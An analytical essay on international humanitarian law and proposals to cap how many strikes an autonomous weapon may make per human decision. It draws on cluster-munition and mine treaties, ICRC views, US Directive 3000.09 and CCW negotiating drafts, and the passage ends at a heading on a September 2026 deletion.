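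Legal reviewers can turn such findings into conditions of use. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The ICRC says reviewers need to understand the weapon well enough to anticipate how it will behave in its normal or expected uses. A reviewer might approve the launcher for open desert but not for farmland. However, the review may take place years before an attack, so the commander cannot learn from it who will be in a particular square at the time.

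Training on weapons effects is already demanding in some armed forces. The Joint Targeting School's course lasts five days, and students must score at least 80% in both a practical and a written exam or repeat the whole course. NATO, Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands have schools that use the same material. However, the course trains analysts, not commanders, and none of its 13 listed lessons mentions weapons that choose their own aim points. The Patriot accidents show what can happen when users do not learn which harmless objects a system tends to misclassify.

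The commander also needs current intelligence about the area. According to the ICRC, staff must keep collecting and analysing information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. In the American procedure, analysts must warn the commander of the additional risk unless they have imagery less than 90 days old. Recent imagery would show the launcher's commander where the houses are, but not which vehicles will drive past them 50 minutes into the search.

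A commander can use feedback after each strike to correct a poor estimate. A separate drone might show that the fragments reached further than expected or that a burning tank had set fire to a barn. The commander could then stop the attack or exclude more of the square. Other harm takes longer to appear. A hospital's generators may run for a day after it loses mains power, so feedback during an hour-long attack would not show the full effect.

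Even for ordinary strikes, experts disagree about how well armed forces learn from results. Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data* reports that studies in 2010 and 2018 called for the US military to check its estimates against the actual results of strikes, which could show whether it systematically underestimates casualties. The Pentagon says that its process is rigorous and that it routinely updates its method using analysis of weapons and strikes. Either way, past strikes at known aim points would reveal more about a warhead's effects than about where an autonomous weapon will use it.

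### Can commanders rely on a weapon to avoid civilians?

A weapon might also carry a profile of things it must not hit, and call off a strike if it detected, say, a medical emblem near the target. Moyes suggests that commanders should not count on such features when they estimate civilian harm. An ambulance may have no visible marking, and the law presumes that people and ordinary civilian objects are protected without requiring them to identify themselves. He finds some simpler cases easier to accept, such as a ship's defence system that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire.

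If a commander must ignore these features completely when estimating harm, they have no reason, based on that estimate, to prefer a weapon that reliably avoids people over one that does not. The ICRC is more flexible. It does not think technical features are enough to fulfil the duty to take precautions, but it accepts that they matter when a commander chooses between autonomous weapons. A reasonable compromise would be to choose the weapon with the feature but decide whether the attack is acceptable as if the feature might fail.

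### What machine learning makes harder to know

With a pressure mine, anyone who knows the threshold can work out that a bus will set it off. Machine learning makes this reasoning much harder, because the software learns to recognise a target from examples and nobody writes down the conditions it uses. Moyes points out that the objects it mistakes for a target may not resemble the target in any way a person can see. Testers can therefore find these mistakes only by trying different objects, and they cannot try everything. They might measure how often the launcher's munitions attack buses and excavators without discovering that the munitions also attack a certain type of grain dryer.

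The ICRC thinks that weapons using machine learning are likely to be too unpredictable to use lawfully, and is especially concerned about those that can change how they function after an attack begins. It has a similar concern about complex swarms, whose members may interact in unexpected ways. Predictions about such a swarm would have to be probabilistic, and the ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate its effects from them.

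This argument is strong for a weapon that keeps learning after launch, because earlier test results may no longer apply. The ICRC says a change that affects how the weapon selects or engages targets requires a new legal review, which nobody could carry out during an attack. Moyes anticipates that a state might try to avoid a new review by arguing that its reviewers had already approved the weapon's ability to change.

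The argument is weaker for software that stays fixed after testing. Commanders already rely on probabilities when they use ordinary weapons, and the American procedure uses 90% circles and 10% chances of injury. A learned profile might even make fewer mistakes than a simple one based on heat and shape. The strength of the argument then depends on whether testers have measured the profile's mistakes in conditions similar to those of the attack.

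### How much understanding is enough?

Some states expect new technology to make the effects of force easier to foresee. In 2019 the United Kingdom told the CCW expert group that emerging technology could improve commanders' awareness and offer "lower-yield and higher-precision" options for operations in cities. The farmhouse example supports this, since the smaller warhead reduced the share of the map in danger from 28% to about 0.1%. Moyes accepts that technology may help, but replies that states have set no clear limits on how much explosive force a sensor-targeted weapon may use. Using a smaller warhead also does not help the commander foresee what the weapon will hit.

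Defenders of autonomous weapons can also point out that the proportionality rule requires only the reasonable expectation that Schmitt and Thurnher describe, not certainty, and that gunners do not know exactly where each shell will land either. On this view, the launcher's commander needs a reasonable estimate of the total harm, based on relevant tests, recent intelligence and a realistic range of possible strikes. However, the estimate is hardly reasonable if the commander did not ask what else matches the profile.

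The ICRC also asks for a "reasonable degree of certainty" about the weapon's effects rather than complete certainty. But it applies this standard to every possible strike and expects the user to understand the sensors, the target profile and the risk of malfunction. Because this is so difficult around civilians, the ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to places where there are none.

Moyes would require a commander to understand what the warhead does and what else it might strike, and to judge the attack without assuming that the machine will spare civilians. He sets no numerical standard, and his requirements are less restrictive than the ICRC's position, but they would rule out relying on a general assurance that the weapon is precise.

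A launch of 40 penetrators into an empty desert could meet any of these standards if the munitions had been tested in similar terrain. The same launch among the 100 farmhouses might satisfy Schmitt and Thurnher's approach if there was little civilian traffic and the munitions could not strike near a house, but it would not meet the ICRC's recommendation. A commander launching 40 fragmentation warheads over a busy town would struggle to form a reasonable expectation under any of these standards.

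## Has weapons law limited numbers before?

States have written a numerical limit into a weapons treaty before, for munitions that choose targets by sensor. In May 2008, 107 governments adopted the *Convention on Cluster Munitions* in Dublin. It bans munitions that scatter small explosive submunitions but exempts a narrow group that search for individual vehicles. To be exempt, a munition must contain fewer than ten submunitions. Older mine treaties instead limit how long a mine stays dangerous or where soldiers may lay it.

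### The five conditions

A typical cluster munition spreads explosions over a wide area. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), a history of the treaty, describes a French artillery shell that scattered 63 submunitions of 244 grams each over 10,000 to 18,000 square metres. Many submunitions also fail to explode on landing and lie in fields for years. According to *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (Riordan, 2014), up to four million submunitions fell on Lebanon in the 2006 war, and the war changed many governments' minds about a ban.

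The Convention bans any conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms, but Article 2(2)(c) excludes munitions that meet five conditions. Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) restates all five.

| Condition | What it does |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | Limits how many explosions, and how many duds, one munition can cause |
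| Each weighs more than 4 kilograms | Rules out small bomblets |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | Rules out submunitions that explode wherever they land |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Destroys a submunition that has not gone off against a target |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Makes a submunition inert if self-destruction fails, for example when its battery runs down |

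The weight condition also limits numbers. The French shell's 63 submunitions weighed about 15 kilograms in total, which is enough for only three submunitions of more than 4 kilograms each.

A munition must meet all five conditions to be excluded from the ban, so having few submunitions is not enough. In 2010, Article 36 publicised a concern that the British Starstreak missile might be banned even though it has only three submunitions. The Convention also excludes weapons designed only for air defence, but the manufacturer had advertised Starstreak for other uses too.

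### How negotiators arrived at "fewer than ten"

Before the Dublin talks, Britain had already used the number ten to argue for keeping a weapon, the CRV-7 helicopter rocket, which carried nine M73 bomblets. Amnesty International UK's *Agencies accuse UK government of reclassifying cluster bomb* reports that the government listed the rocket as a cluster munition in November 2006 but reclassified it the following July. According to The Herald's *The great British bomb scandal*, the Ministry of Defence held that a cluster bomb had to have ten bomblets per rocket. A government statement reposted by DefenceTalk defended the rocket partly by saying it had "less than 10 sub-munitions".

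At a conference in Vienna in December 2007, other governments did not yet widely support proposals to exempt munitions with few submunitions, according to *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie, 2008). Proposals to exempt munitions based on reliability or sensors also lacked wide support.

In Dublin, Don MacKay, a New Zealand ambassador, led the talks on the definition. He asked the supporters of each exemption to justify it on humanitarian grounds. Norway proposed requiring a weapon to meet all of several criteria, including having fewer than ten submunitions. By the Thursday of the first week, MacKay had a similar text that he thought could win agreement. It contained every condition in the final list except the minimum weight, which Norway had also proposed and negotiators added in the second week.

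Several states objected to any such exemption. Borrie names Costa Rica, Kenya, Jamaica, Lebanon, Mexico and Zambia as especially active, and MacKay's text recorded a formal proposal to delete the whole paragraph.

Richard Moyes objected to the number in particular. Eleven years before he proposed his two duties, he negotiated definitions in Dublin for the Cluster Munition Coalition, a campaign of non-governmental organisations. He tried to steer governments away from exemptions based on number, self-destruction or direct fire, and argued that cluster munitions should be defined by their spreading of explosive force across an area. He and his colleagues still helped draft the exemption because they feared that refusing would leave the decision to governments that wanted a wider one. Some campaigners, whose slogan was "NO exceptions, NO delays and NO loopholes", accused them of conceding too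 much.

It is not clear why the negotiators chose ten. The British definition used the same number, but this does not show that Norway or MacKay took it from the British. The British may have hoped that this limit would exempt their rocket, but it did not, because the bomblets failed other conditions.

### Three sensor-fuzed weapons

The exemption was meant for weapons such as BONUS, the shell whose two submunitions search separately for armoured vehicles, and the similar German SMArt 155, which also carries two. Two is well under the limit, and Borrie confirms that the ban covers neither weapon. Riordan thinks such weapons clearly do not produce the area effects and risks that the treaty addresses.

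The American CBU-97, also called the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, is a bomb that works in a similar way but releases many more warheads. It is usually described as containing ten canisters, each of which throws out four small disc-shaped warheads called skeets. That makes 40 warheads, as many as the invented launcher has. Even if only the canisters counted, there would be ten, one too many. Its maker, Textron, argued that the bomb should not count as a cluster munition because it attacks individual targets and has several ways of becoming inert if it fails.

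The treaty still bans the CBU-97. According to Borrie, it has too many submunitions and each weighs less than 4 kilograms. EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament eLearning's *Cluster munitions* also treats it as banned, because a weapon must meet all the conditions to be exempt. The weight condition alone would have banned it, so the limit on number did not change the result.

A weapon that falls outside the ban can still be unlawful in a particular attack. In a legal commentary that Article 36 quotes, Nystuen and Casey-Maslen consider an attack with sensor-fuzed munitions more likely to be lawful in a desert full of military vehicles than in a populated area with mixed traffic.

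### Limits on time and place in the law on mines

The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine contact mines covers weapons that explode when anything touches them. A free-floating mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must do so once they have missed. Each mine can explode only once, but the treaty does not limit how many mines a ship may lay.

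The CCW's amended protocol on mines, adopted in 1996, combines limits on place and time. It allows soldiers to use long-lasting anti-personnel mines only in a marked area that military personnel monitor, with fencing or other means "to ensure the effective exclusion of civilians". Anti-personnel mines used elsewhere must be designed so that at least 90% destroy themselves within 30 days and no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. (The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty went further and banned anti-personnel mines altogether for the states that joined it.)

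These rules reduce the number of wrong strikes only indirectly. Suppose civilians set off one mine in a large field every five days. If the field becomes harmless after 30 days, they will set off about six, compared with 73 if it stays live for a year. But if several hundred refugees cross the field on the first night, the 30-day limit does not protect them, and the only limit on how many mines they set off is the number in the ground.

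Fencing can protect people better than a time limit because it keeps them away from the mines. But it works only while somebody maintains it. Article 36 notes that fences decay, that the soldiers watching them may have to flee, and that relying on fences shifts some of the burden of avoiding harm onto civilians.

The hypothetical launcher already has limits on area and time, since its munitions search one square for one hour. Under those limits, all 40 munitions could still strike in the first two minutes.

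### How close is the comparison with cluster munitions?

Moyes reads the submunition limit as a precedent. In an endnote to his 2019 paper for Article 36, he writes that the limit effectively contains the number of applications of force "with each human use of the weapon system". This is true when a gunner fires a single shell. But the treaty limits submunitions per munition, not per attack, so a battery that fires 20 BONUS shells at one area releases 40 submunitions without coming closer to the limit.

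The British rocket carried nine bomblets, so the treaty would have allowed it if the only condition had been fewer than ten per munition. Yet according to Amnesty International UK, one helicopter pod could deliver 171 bomblets, the load of 19 rockets.

Whether the limit applies can also depend on how a weapon is packaged. If a manufacturer put the launcher's 40 munitions inside one large rocket, and each weighed less than 20 kilograms, the Convention would ban the rocket. If the munitions left the launcher one by one under their own power, the Convention probably would not apply, because each would be a separate munition with one warhead. The commander would be equally unsure what the 40 warheads might hit in either case, and a limit tied to one human activation would treat the two designs alike.

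The submunition limit is much easier to check than a cap on an autonomous weapon. Anyone who takes a BONUS shell apart can count its two submunitions, and the manufacturer would have to design a new shell to fit twelve. A cap on the launcher might be only an order, or a software setting that an operator can change from 10 to 40 shortly before launch. An inspector could see from the software which settings were possible, but would need a reliable record of the attack to know which one the commander had used. Counting craters would not show this, because ten strikes could result from a cap of 10, or from a cap of 40 if the weapons found only ten vehicles.

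The difference is smaller than it appears, because some caps on autonomous weapons could be physical, such as a launcher with only eight tubes, and because the Convention relies on reports and consultation instead of routine inspections. Riordan explains that states must report the types, quantities and technical characteristics of their stockpiles every year, and can seek clarification from one another through the UN Secretary-General. These reports are useful because the features they describe don't change between uses. A yearly report would show very little about a setting that operators change before each launch.

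The Convention also regulates a product, whereas Moyes's duty concerns what a commander does in a particular attack. A state that has joined the Convention may not use a CBU-97 even against a tank column in an empty desert, where Moyes's duty might allow 40 strikes. A product rule is simpler to teach and enforce, but it applies regardless of the surroundings. The rule on fenced minefields is closer to Moyes's duty in this respect, because it governs how soldiers use a weapon and whether civilians can reach it.

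The two limits address different dangers. The Convention's conditions are meant to prevent indiscriminate effects over an area and harm from unexploded submunitions. Moyes is mainly concerned that a sensor will repeatedly mistake a civilian object for a target, which can happen even if every warhead explodes on time and damages only the object it strikes. The reasons for the Convention's limit therefore do not show that ten would be a sensible number for autonomous weapons.

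### Can states agree on a somewhat arbitrary number?

States can agree on round numbers as legal limits, and they did so long before the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. In the Saint Petersburg Declaration of 1868, they renounced explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, a round figure that separated exploding bullets from artillery shells. The 30-day and 120-day limits in the mines protocol are round figures too. None of these numbers marks a point at which a weapon suddenly becomes more dangerous. A submunition limit of nine or eleven would have served much the same purpose as ten.

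However, the negotiating states gave up very little by accepting the number in the cluster munitions treaty. The exemption was meant for two weapons with two submunitions each, and the weight condition already excluded the CBU-97. Any limit from "fewer than three" upwards would have given the same result for all three weapons. Governments did give up other weapons they had wanted to keep, including the British M73, but other conditions were enough to ban those.

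A number for autonomous weapons would be harder to agree on because more would depend on it. A limit of fewer than ten strikes per activation would affect the launcher and could affect the guns and missiles that many armed forces already own to defend ships. Each government would have a reason to argue for a number just above what its own weapons need, as Britain did with its nine-bomblet rocket.

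The United States, Russia and China also stayed out of the process that produced the cluster munitions treaty. The Arms Control Association's *107 Countries Approve Cluster Munitions Treaty* describes the exemption as partly reflecting an American preference for technical improvements over a complete ban, although the United States did not take part in the Dublin talks. The limit is therefore evidence of what willing states can agree among themselves.

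The mines protocol is better evidence of what the major military powers might accept, because CCW members, including those three, adopted it by consensus. It sets precise figures for how soon and how reliably mines must stop working, but no maximum number of mines or explosions. None of these treaties limits how many times a commander may apply force in one attack.

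## Should the rule fix a number, let the commander set one, or state a general duty?

A rule limiting how many times an autonomous weapon may apply force in one attack could take three forms. A treaty could fix one number for every attack, such as ten. It could require the commander to set a number for each attack. Or it could state a general duty to keep the number within what the commander's legal judgement can cover, without requiring a figure. Moyes's wording, "set or controlled", would fit either a commander's number or the general duty.

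### The case for each rule

A number fixed by treaty is the easiest rule to apply. Commanders know before launch how many strikes the rule allows, engineers can build the limit into a weapon, and a court does not have to work out what anyone was thinking. A fixed number also protects civilians from a careless or badly informed commander. In his paper for Article 36, Moyes accepts that states could draw clear lines this way but doubts they could avoid an arbitrary figure.

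A universal limit on strikes would be somewhat arbitrary, but states have accepted such numbers before, as with submunitions. The bigger problem is that attacks differ so much. A universal limit would be like setting the same speed limit for motorways and streets with schools. Armed forces limited to ten strikes might also choose larger warheads, and some commanders might assume they may always use all ten.

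A commander can take account of the place, the weapon and the latest intelligence when setting the cap. As a rough guide, if the commander would accept at most *H* expected wrong strikes, and each strike has a probability *p* of being wrong, the cap should be no higher than *H*/*p*. With *H* = 0.2, the cap is 40 strikes if *p* is 0.5% and ten if *p* is 2%, while even one strike is too many if *p* is 30%. The law sets no value for *H*, and *p* is usually uncertain, so the formula can only inform the commander's judgement. Still, having to write down a number makes the commander think about both values.

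The main weakness of letting the commander set the number is that the commander can always choose the launcher's full capacity. If the launcher holds 40 munitions, 40 may become the default on a form that nobody reads. States could reduce this risk by requiring a written reason for the number, or a senior officer's approval above a certain level.

A general duty is the most adaptable of the three options. Boulanin and colleagues recommend that new rules focus on human obligations instead of technological fixes, so that the rules stay useful as weapons change. A general duty fits that recommendation. It is also harder to evade by redefining "attack", because a commander who has launched more strikes than they could judge has broken it however they define the word.

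However, a general duty gives little guidance in advance. Given the same facts, one competent commander might settle on five strikes and another on 40, and it would be hard to show that either was wrong. Moyes notes that many states in the CCW talks consider existing law sufficient, but that it is unclear whether they agree on what that law requires. A general duty on numbers could leave the same disagreement unresolved.

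### What exactly should be counted?

A numerical limit must specify what it counts, such as engagements or applications of force. A ship that fires two interceptors at one incoming missile carries out one engagement but applies force twice. A limit on engagements makes more sense for the ship, because a second shot at the same missile adds little risk of hitting something else.

For the hypothetical launcher, limiting applications of force is better than limiting engagements, because a second warhead can still injure bystanders when it hits a wreck. Counting engagements would also require a person or software to decide whether two munitions had struck the same lorry or two similar ones.

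Swarms make it hard to decide what counts as one weapon. Moyes's definition covers a system whose sensing, analysis and force are spread over several platforms, so a drone that finds a tank and another that strikes it can form one system. The definition does not settle whether 40 munitions that can each perform all three functions are one system or 40. If they are 40, a limit of one strike per system would allow all 40 strikes.

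The problem largely disappears if everything released under one human decision is counted together. The count would then be the same whether one operator launched all 40 munitions or ten operators launched four each on the same commander's order.

The count should restart only with re-authorisation, not with relaunch alone. Suppose a reusable drone strikes four vehicles, lands, reloads with four more missiles and returns to the same area under the same order. If the count restarted at each take-off, the drone could keep striking all day under a cap of four.

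Under a cap of ten strikes, a commander might also declare four attacks of ten strikes each. This would be legitimate if the attacks covered different places and the commander had properly assessed each one, but it would be evasion if four identical orders sent munitions into the same square at the same time. Moyes argues in a paper for Article 36 that a system should not move from one attack to the next without a distinct human legal decision. By the same reasoning, each of the four attacks needs its own decision, and if the commander only copies one assessment four times, a single cap of ten should cover them all.

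Even then, two commanders who do not know of each other's plans could each send ten munitions into the same village. Only a headquarters that sees both plans can prevent this, for example by limiting the total number of autonomous strikes in an area during a given period.

### Keeping a shared count

Munitions that share targeting data should also share a count, because they can pass on mistakes. If one munition labels a bus as a tank and sends that label to the others, several may attack the bus.

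A shared count is difficult to keep when communications fail. Suppose 40 munitions have a joint cap of ten strikes, and jamming splits them into two groups of 20 before any has struck. If each group counts only its own strikes, the total could reach 20. A safer design would issue ten electronic permissions at launch, each valid for one strike, and prevent any munition from striking without one. The total could then never exceed ten, however badly communications failed.

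This safety makes the attack less effective. Suppose each of the 40 munitions has a 30% chance of finding a vehicle. On average, 12 will find one, but only three will strike if the ten that hold permissions cannot transfer them. With working links, a munition that had found nothing could transfer its permission to one that had found a vehicle.

Munitions that do not communicate, such as the two in a BONUS shell, cannot keep a shared count of their strikes. The commander can limit those strikes only by releasing or arming fewer munitions.

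### A ship, a town and a desert

Suppose an enemy fires 12 missiles at a ship, and each of the ship's interceptors has an independent 70% chance of stopping the missile it is aimed at. If the ship fires two interceptors at each missile, about one missile gets through on average. Under a treaty limit of ten applications of force, the ship's best choice is to fire one interceptor at each of ten missiles, and about five get through. If the limit were ten engagements instead, the ship could fire two interceptors at each of ten missiles, but about three would still get through.

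A limit set by the commander would work much better here. If intelligence suggests that the enemy can fire at most 30 missiles at once, the captain could set the cap at 30 engagements. The system would then reach the cap only if the intelligence was wrong or the system was firing at things that were not enemy missiles, and the crew would urgently need to know about either. A general duty would also allow the ship to defend itself, but it would not provide this warning.

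Suppose the launcher's 40 munitions search a square near a town. The square contains 12 tanks and 100 civilian vehicles, and another 100 civilian vehicles arrive during the hour. As in the earlier example, the sensor correctly identifies 95% of tanks and 95% of civilian vehicles. If the munitions examine every vehicle and hit none twice, they will strike about 11 tanks and ten civilian vehicles. A treaty limit of ten strikes would reduce this to about five of each. A commander who expected to strike as many civilian vehicles as tanks could hardly call the attack lawful just because it complied with the limit.

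A commander who worked this out would have to cancel the launch, or set the cap at one and have a person check every target before approving a strike. The general duty should lead to the same decision, but a commander who had not done the calculation might not notice the problem.

In the desert, suppose the same square contains 60 tanks and two civilian vehicles. All 40 munitions will find targets, and the expected number of wrong strikes is about 0.07. A treaty limit of ten would spare about 30 tanks in each attack and prevent one wrong strike in every 19 attacks. The commander could reasonably set the cap at 40, or at 20 with a pause for review in case the enemy had left and refugees had arrived.

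These cases favour a treaty that states the general duty and also requires the commander to set and record a number. States could add fixed numbers for narrow classes of attack. For searches near towns, for example, they could fix the number at one, so that a person would have to approve every target.

### Trading the number against other limits

A commander can also reduce wrong strikes by shrinking the area, shortening the search or tightening the target profile. The table applies each of these limits separately to the attack near the town. The figures rest on four assumptions: vehicles are spread evenly, traffic arrives steadily, strikes come in random order, and even a short search is long enough to examine every vehicle. The last column shows the results if there are ten times as many civilian vehicles as the commander expected.

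| Limit | Tanks hit | Wrong strikes | Wrong strikes with ten times the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original 40 munitions | 11.4 | 10 | 36 |
| Half the area | 5.7 | 5 | 36 |
| 15 minutes instead of an hour | 11.4 | 6.3 | 34 |
| Profile that accepts 1% of civilian vehicles and 80% of tanks | 9.6 | 2 | 20 |
| Cap of 10 strikes | 5.3 | 4.7 | 9 |

If the commander's estimate of traffic is right, the tighter profile is the best single limit, because it prevents eight wrong strikes while sparing about two tanks. The cap does about as well as halving the area, since each roughly halves both correct and wrong strikes.

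If the estimate is badly wrong, the cap protects civilians far better than the other limits. Halving the area barely helps, because even half of it contains more than enough matching vehicles to use up all 40 munitions. A cap is most useful as a safeguard against misjudging the area, and it should not replace a good target profile.

These limits can also substitute for one another. A commander who could establish that the road through the square was closed might reasonably allow more strikes, while one who had to use an older sensor with a looser target profile should allow fewer. Boulanin and colleagues note that some controls may be necessary in all circumstances, while the need for others depends on context. A number set by the commander can reflect these trade-offs, but one fixed by treaty would have to assume a typical area, duration and target profile.

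### How to enforce a cap

The simplest way to enforce a cap of ten is to release only ten munitions. This needs no software and leaves no spare munitions in the air. If the launcher releases all 40 and a counter stops them after the tenth strike, the other 30 must still land. Even if they disarmed themselves first, this would leave 30 warheads on the ground.

A software counter is more flexible because the commander can choose a new number for each attack. It has to lock by default, so that a munition that loses contact cannot apply force more times than was last authorized. If the operator can raise the cap with one tap during an attack, the counter is little more than a reminder. Requiring a second officer's code to raise the cap would make it a real limit.

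Orders and rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may use force, can limit how many munitions a unit launches and set when it must ask permission to continue. They cost little and apply to old weapons as well as new ones. But they bind only people, and nobody can enforce an order on a munition already out of contact.

Logs can deter commanders from ignoring a cap and help investigators afterwards, but they do not stop strikes. A useful log would record the cap the commander set and the reasons for it, each strike, any change to the cap, and who approved the change. A munition that destroys itself on impact would have to transmit its records first.

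| Method | If the link fails | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying or releasing fewer munitions | Still works | The number of launch tubes, but rarely the load on a given day |
| Software counter on each munition | Still works if it locks by default | Very little without access to the software and its settings |
| Orders and rules of engagement | Cannot stop munitions already in the air | Very little, because armed forces usually keep them secret |
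| Logs | May lose the record of later strikes | Whatever the state agrees to hand over |

The physical limit is the only one that both still works if the link is lost and can be inspected by outsiders. Even so, inspection gives only weak evidence, because a crew can reload a launcher with eight tubes. States could make logs more credible by giving a neutral body a digital fingerprint of each launch order at the time of the attack. In a later inquiry, the state could reveal the order and investigators could confirm that nobody had altered it. This would not prove that the munitions had followed the order.

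### The American rule

The United States has a policy somewhat like a cap with re-authorisation, although it sets no number. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires testing, training and doctrine to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete engagements within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intend. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

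The commander could set a maximum number of strikes as one of those other constraints, but the directive does not require one. Its wording concerns how the weapon completes engagements, so the launcher could make 40 engagements, each within the intended area and hour, and still comply. Adding the number of engagements to the listed constraints would make this rule very close to a commander's cap.

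The US Defense Department's directive requires most autonomous weapons to be approved by three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need. The directive does not cover mines.

The Department of Defense also classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A cap that applied only to autonomous weapons would therefore not cover 30 strikes on a formation an operator had selected. This exemption is reasonable if the formation is isolated, but less so if it is driving through traffic, because the munitions might strike vehicles the operator never selected.

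In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that the directive had last been updated in January 2023. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. This is the directive's first fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions.

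The 90 days ended on 3 September. Almost three weeks later, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the two-stage senior review as current policy and linked to the directive without mentioning a new version. This suggests the Pentagon had not yet published one.

Congress may also change the rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June. The bill would require autonomous weapons to have fail-safe mechanisms, let operators intervene, and record the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository for failures and near misses. Such records could help investigators check whether a weapon had stayed within its cap, though Liang does not mention any limit on the number of strikes. The bill's prospects were uncertain.

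The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion. The Senate bill would put a testing office in charge of checking these weapons. Liang also reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Frequent software updates make any approved number harder to maintain. Wood and Hamilton point out that armed forces have good reasons to retrain a model on recent battlefield data, but that even small changes to the data can significantly alter the model's behaviour. Testing one version can take longer than developing the next. If reviewers approved a maximum of 40 strikes based on one version's error rate, an update could make that number too high. A sensible rule would tie the maximum to a particular software version and lower it after each update until testers had measured the new error rate.

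### Could a cap fail when it is most needed?

The main military objection is that a cap could stop a defensive weapon during the attack it is meant to defeat. In the ship example, a limit of ten let about four more missiles through. An enemy who knew the limit could use it up by sending ten cheap decoys first. A commander could keep their own limit secret, but one set in a treaty would be public.

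This objection is convincing against a low, universal number but less so against a commander's cap, because a ship's captain can set the cap above the largest realistic salvo. The captain can also arrange for someone to extend the cap before it is reached. Suppose the system may fire 24 interceptors and alerts an officer when 12 remain. If it fires one every three seconds, the officer has 36 seconds to approve more, and the defence need not pause. The officer might approve by reflex, as the Patriot crews' experience suggests, but the ship would be no worse defended than without a cap.

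States could also write a separate rule for defence. The Department of Defense does something similar in Directive 3000.09, which exempts supervised weapons from the senior reviews if they defend crewed vehicles, vessels or bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks and fire only at objects, not people. Exempt weapons must still stay within the constraints that the commander and operator intend.

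An exception of this kind has to be narrow. Otherwise, an armed force could call the 40-munition launcher defensive because it protects a base from approaching tanks, and then use it against every vehicle within five kilometres. States could prevent this by limiting the exception to weapons that intercept incoming missiles, shells, drones or aircraft close to whatever they are protecting. Friendly aircraft could still be at risk, as the Patriot accidents show, so the defenders would still need tight target profiles and a way to stop firing.

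The objection can also apply to attacks on land. Suppose enemy tanks are about to overrun friendly troops, jamming has cut the link, and the launcher's munitions have reached their cap of ten. Nobody can authorise more strikes, and soldiers may die. The commander could have set a higher cap because the danger was foreseeable, or could still release more munitions if any remained in the launcher. But if the cap was low because the tanks were surrounded by civilian traffic, further unsupervised strikes would be just as dangerous to those civilians despite the military need. The Department of Defense says its safeguards aim to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. A commander who sets a cap has to strike the same balance before the attack, and will sometimes set it too low.

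## What have states said and agreed about limiting engagements?

By the end of 2026, states had not agreed on any binding limit on how many targets an autonomous weapon may engage before a human decides again. They came closest in a December 2025 draft, which listed "the number of engagements" among the things states should restrict. The Chair of the CCW expert group deleted those words in the last week of talks, and the report the group adopted on 4 September 2026 probably does not contain them.

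### How the number entered the draft

The expert group works by consensus, so any one of the convention's 128 parties can block its conclusions. In 2023, the parties asked it to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the elements could end up in a treaty, a political declaration or something else. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) explains that the Netherlands, as chair, led this work from 2024 through a "rolling text" that it kept revising. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group.

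Earlier texts limited the number of strikes only by implication. In 2021, the ICRC recommended limits on the "duration, geographical scope and scale of use" of autonomous weapons. The expert group's 2023 report, which Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises, called for limits on target types, duration and scope, but did not mention the number of strikes. The rolling text that Article 36 described in early 2025 limited the "scale of the operation". Scale can include the number of strikes, but it can also mean the number of weapons or the size of the area. A commander could therefore call an operation small because it used one launcher to search one small area, even if the launcher struck 40 times.

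The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (2025), from the expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), was more specific. Under this version, states should ensure that the people responsible for a weapon's use can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the scale of the operation. Scale included "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" that the weapon could undertake autonomously.

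An earlier draft may have used the same words. The rolling text does not attribute its clauses to particular states, but In den Bosch later described the first version as his synthesis of states' proposals, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

### What the December clause would have required

In 2019, Moyes proposed a duty under which the number of force applications in an attack would be "set or controlled". The December clause instead applied to the number of engagements, so a second warhead fired at the same vehicle would not have added to the count.

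The clause also limited what the weapon could do "autonomously", which suggests that the count would restart when a human made a new decision. Because the clause did not use the word "attack", a commander could not have raised the limit just by describing one launch as several attacks. This solves much of the problem with Moyes's wording, although the clause did not say what kind of human decision would restart the count.

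It set no maximum number of engagements and did not require commanders to record one. It was closest to a general duty, with a limit on engagements as one of several ways to fulfil it. A state might have argued that it did not also need to limit engagements because a small area and a short search kept the effects under control.

The clause also connected the number of engagements to Moyes's other proposal, that commanders should understand the actual effects of force. Its stated purpose was to let people anticipate and control effects, and limiting engagements was a way to do this. The December text was firmer about understanding effects than about limiting engagements. It said that states "should" restrict how often an autonomous weapon engages, but that using one "is prohibited" if its effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited as international humanitarian law requires.

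### The deletion in September 2026

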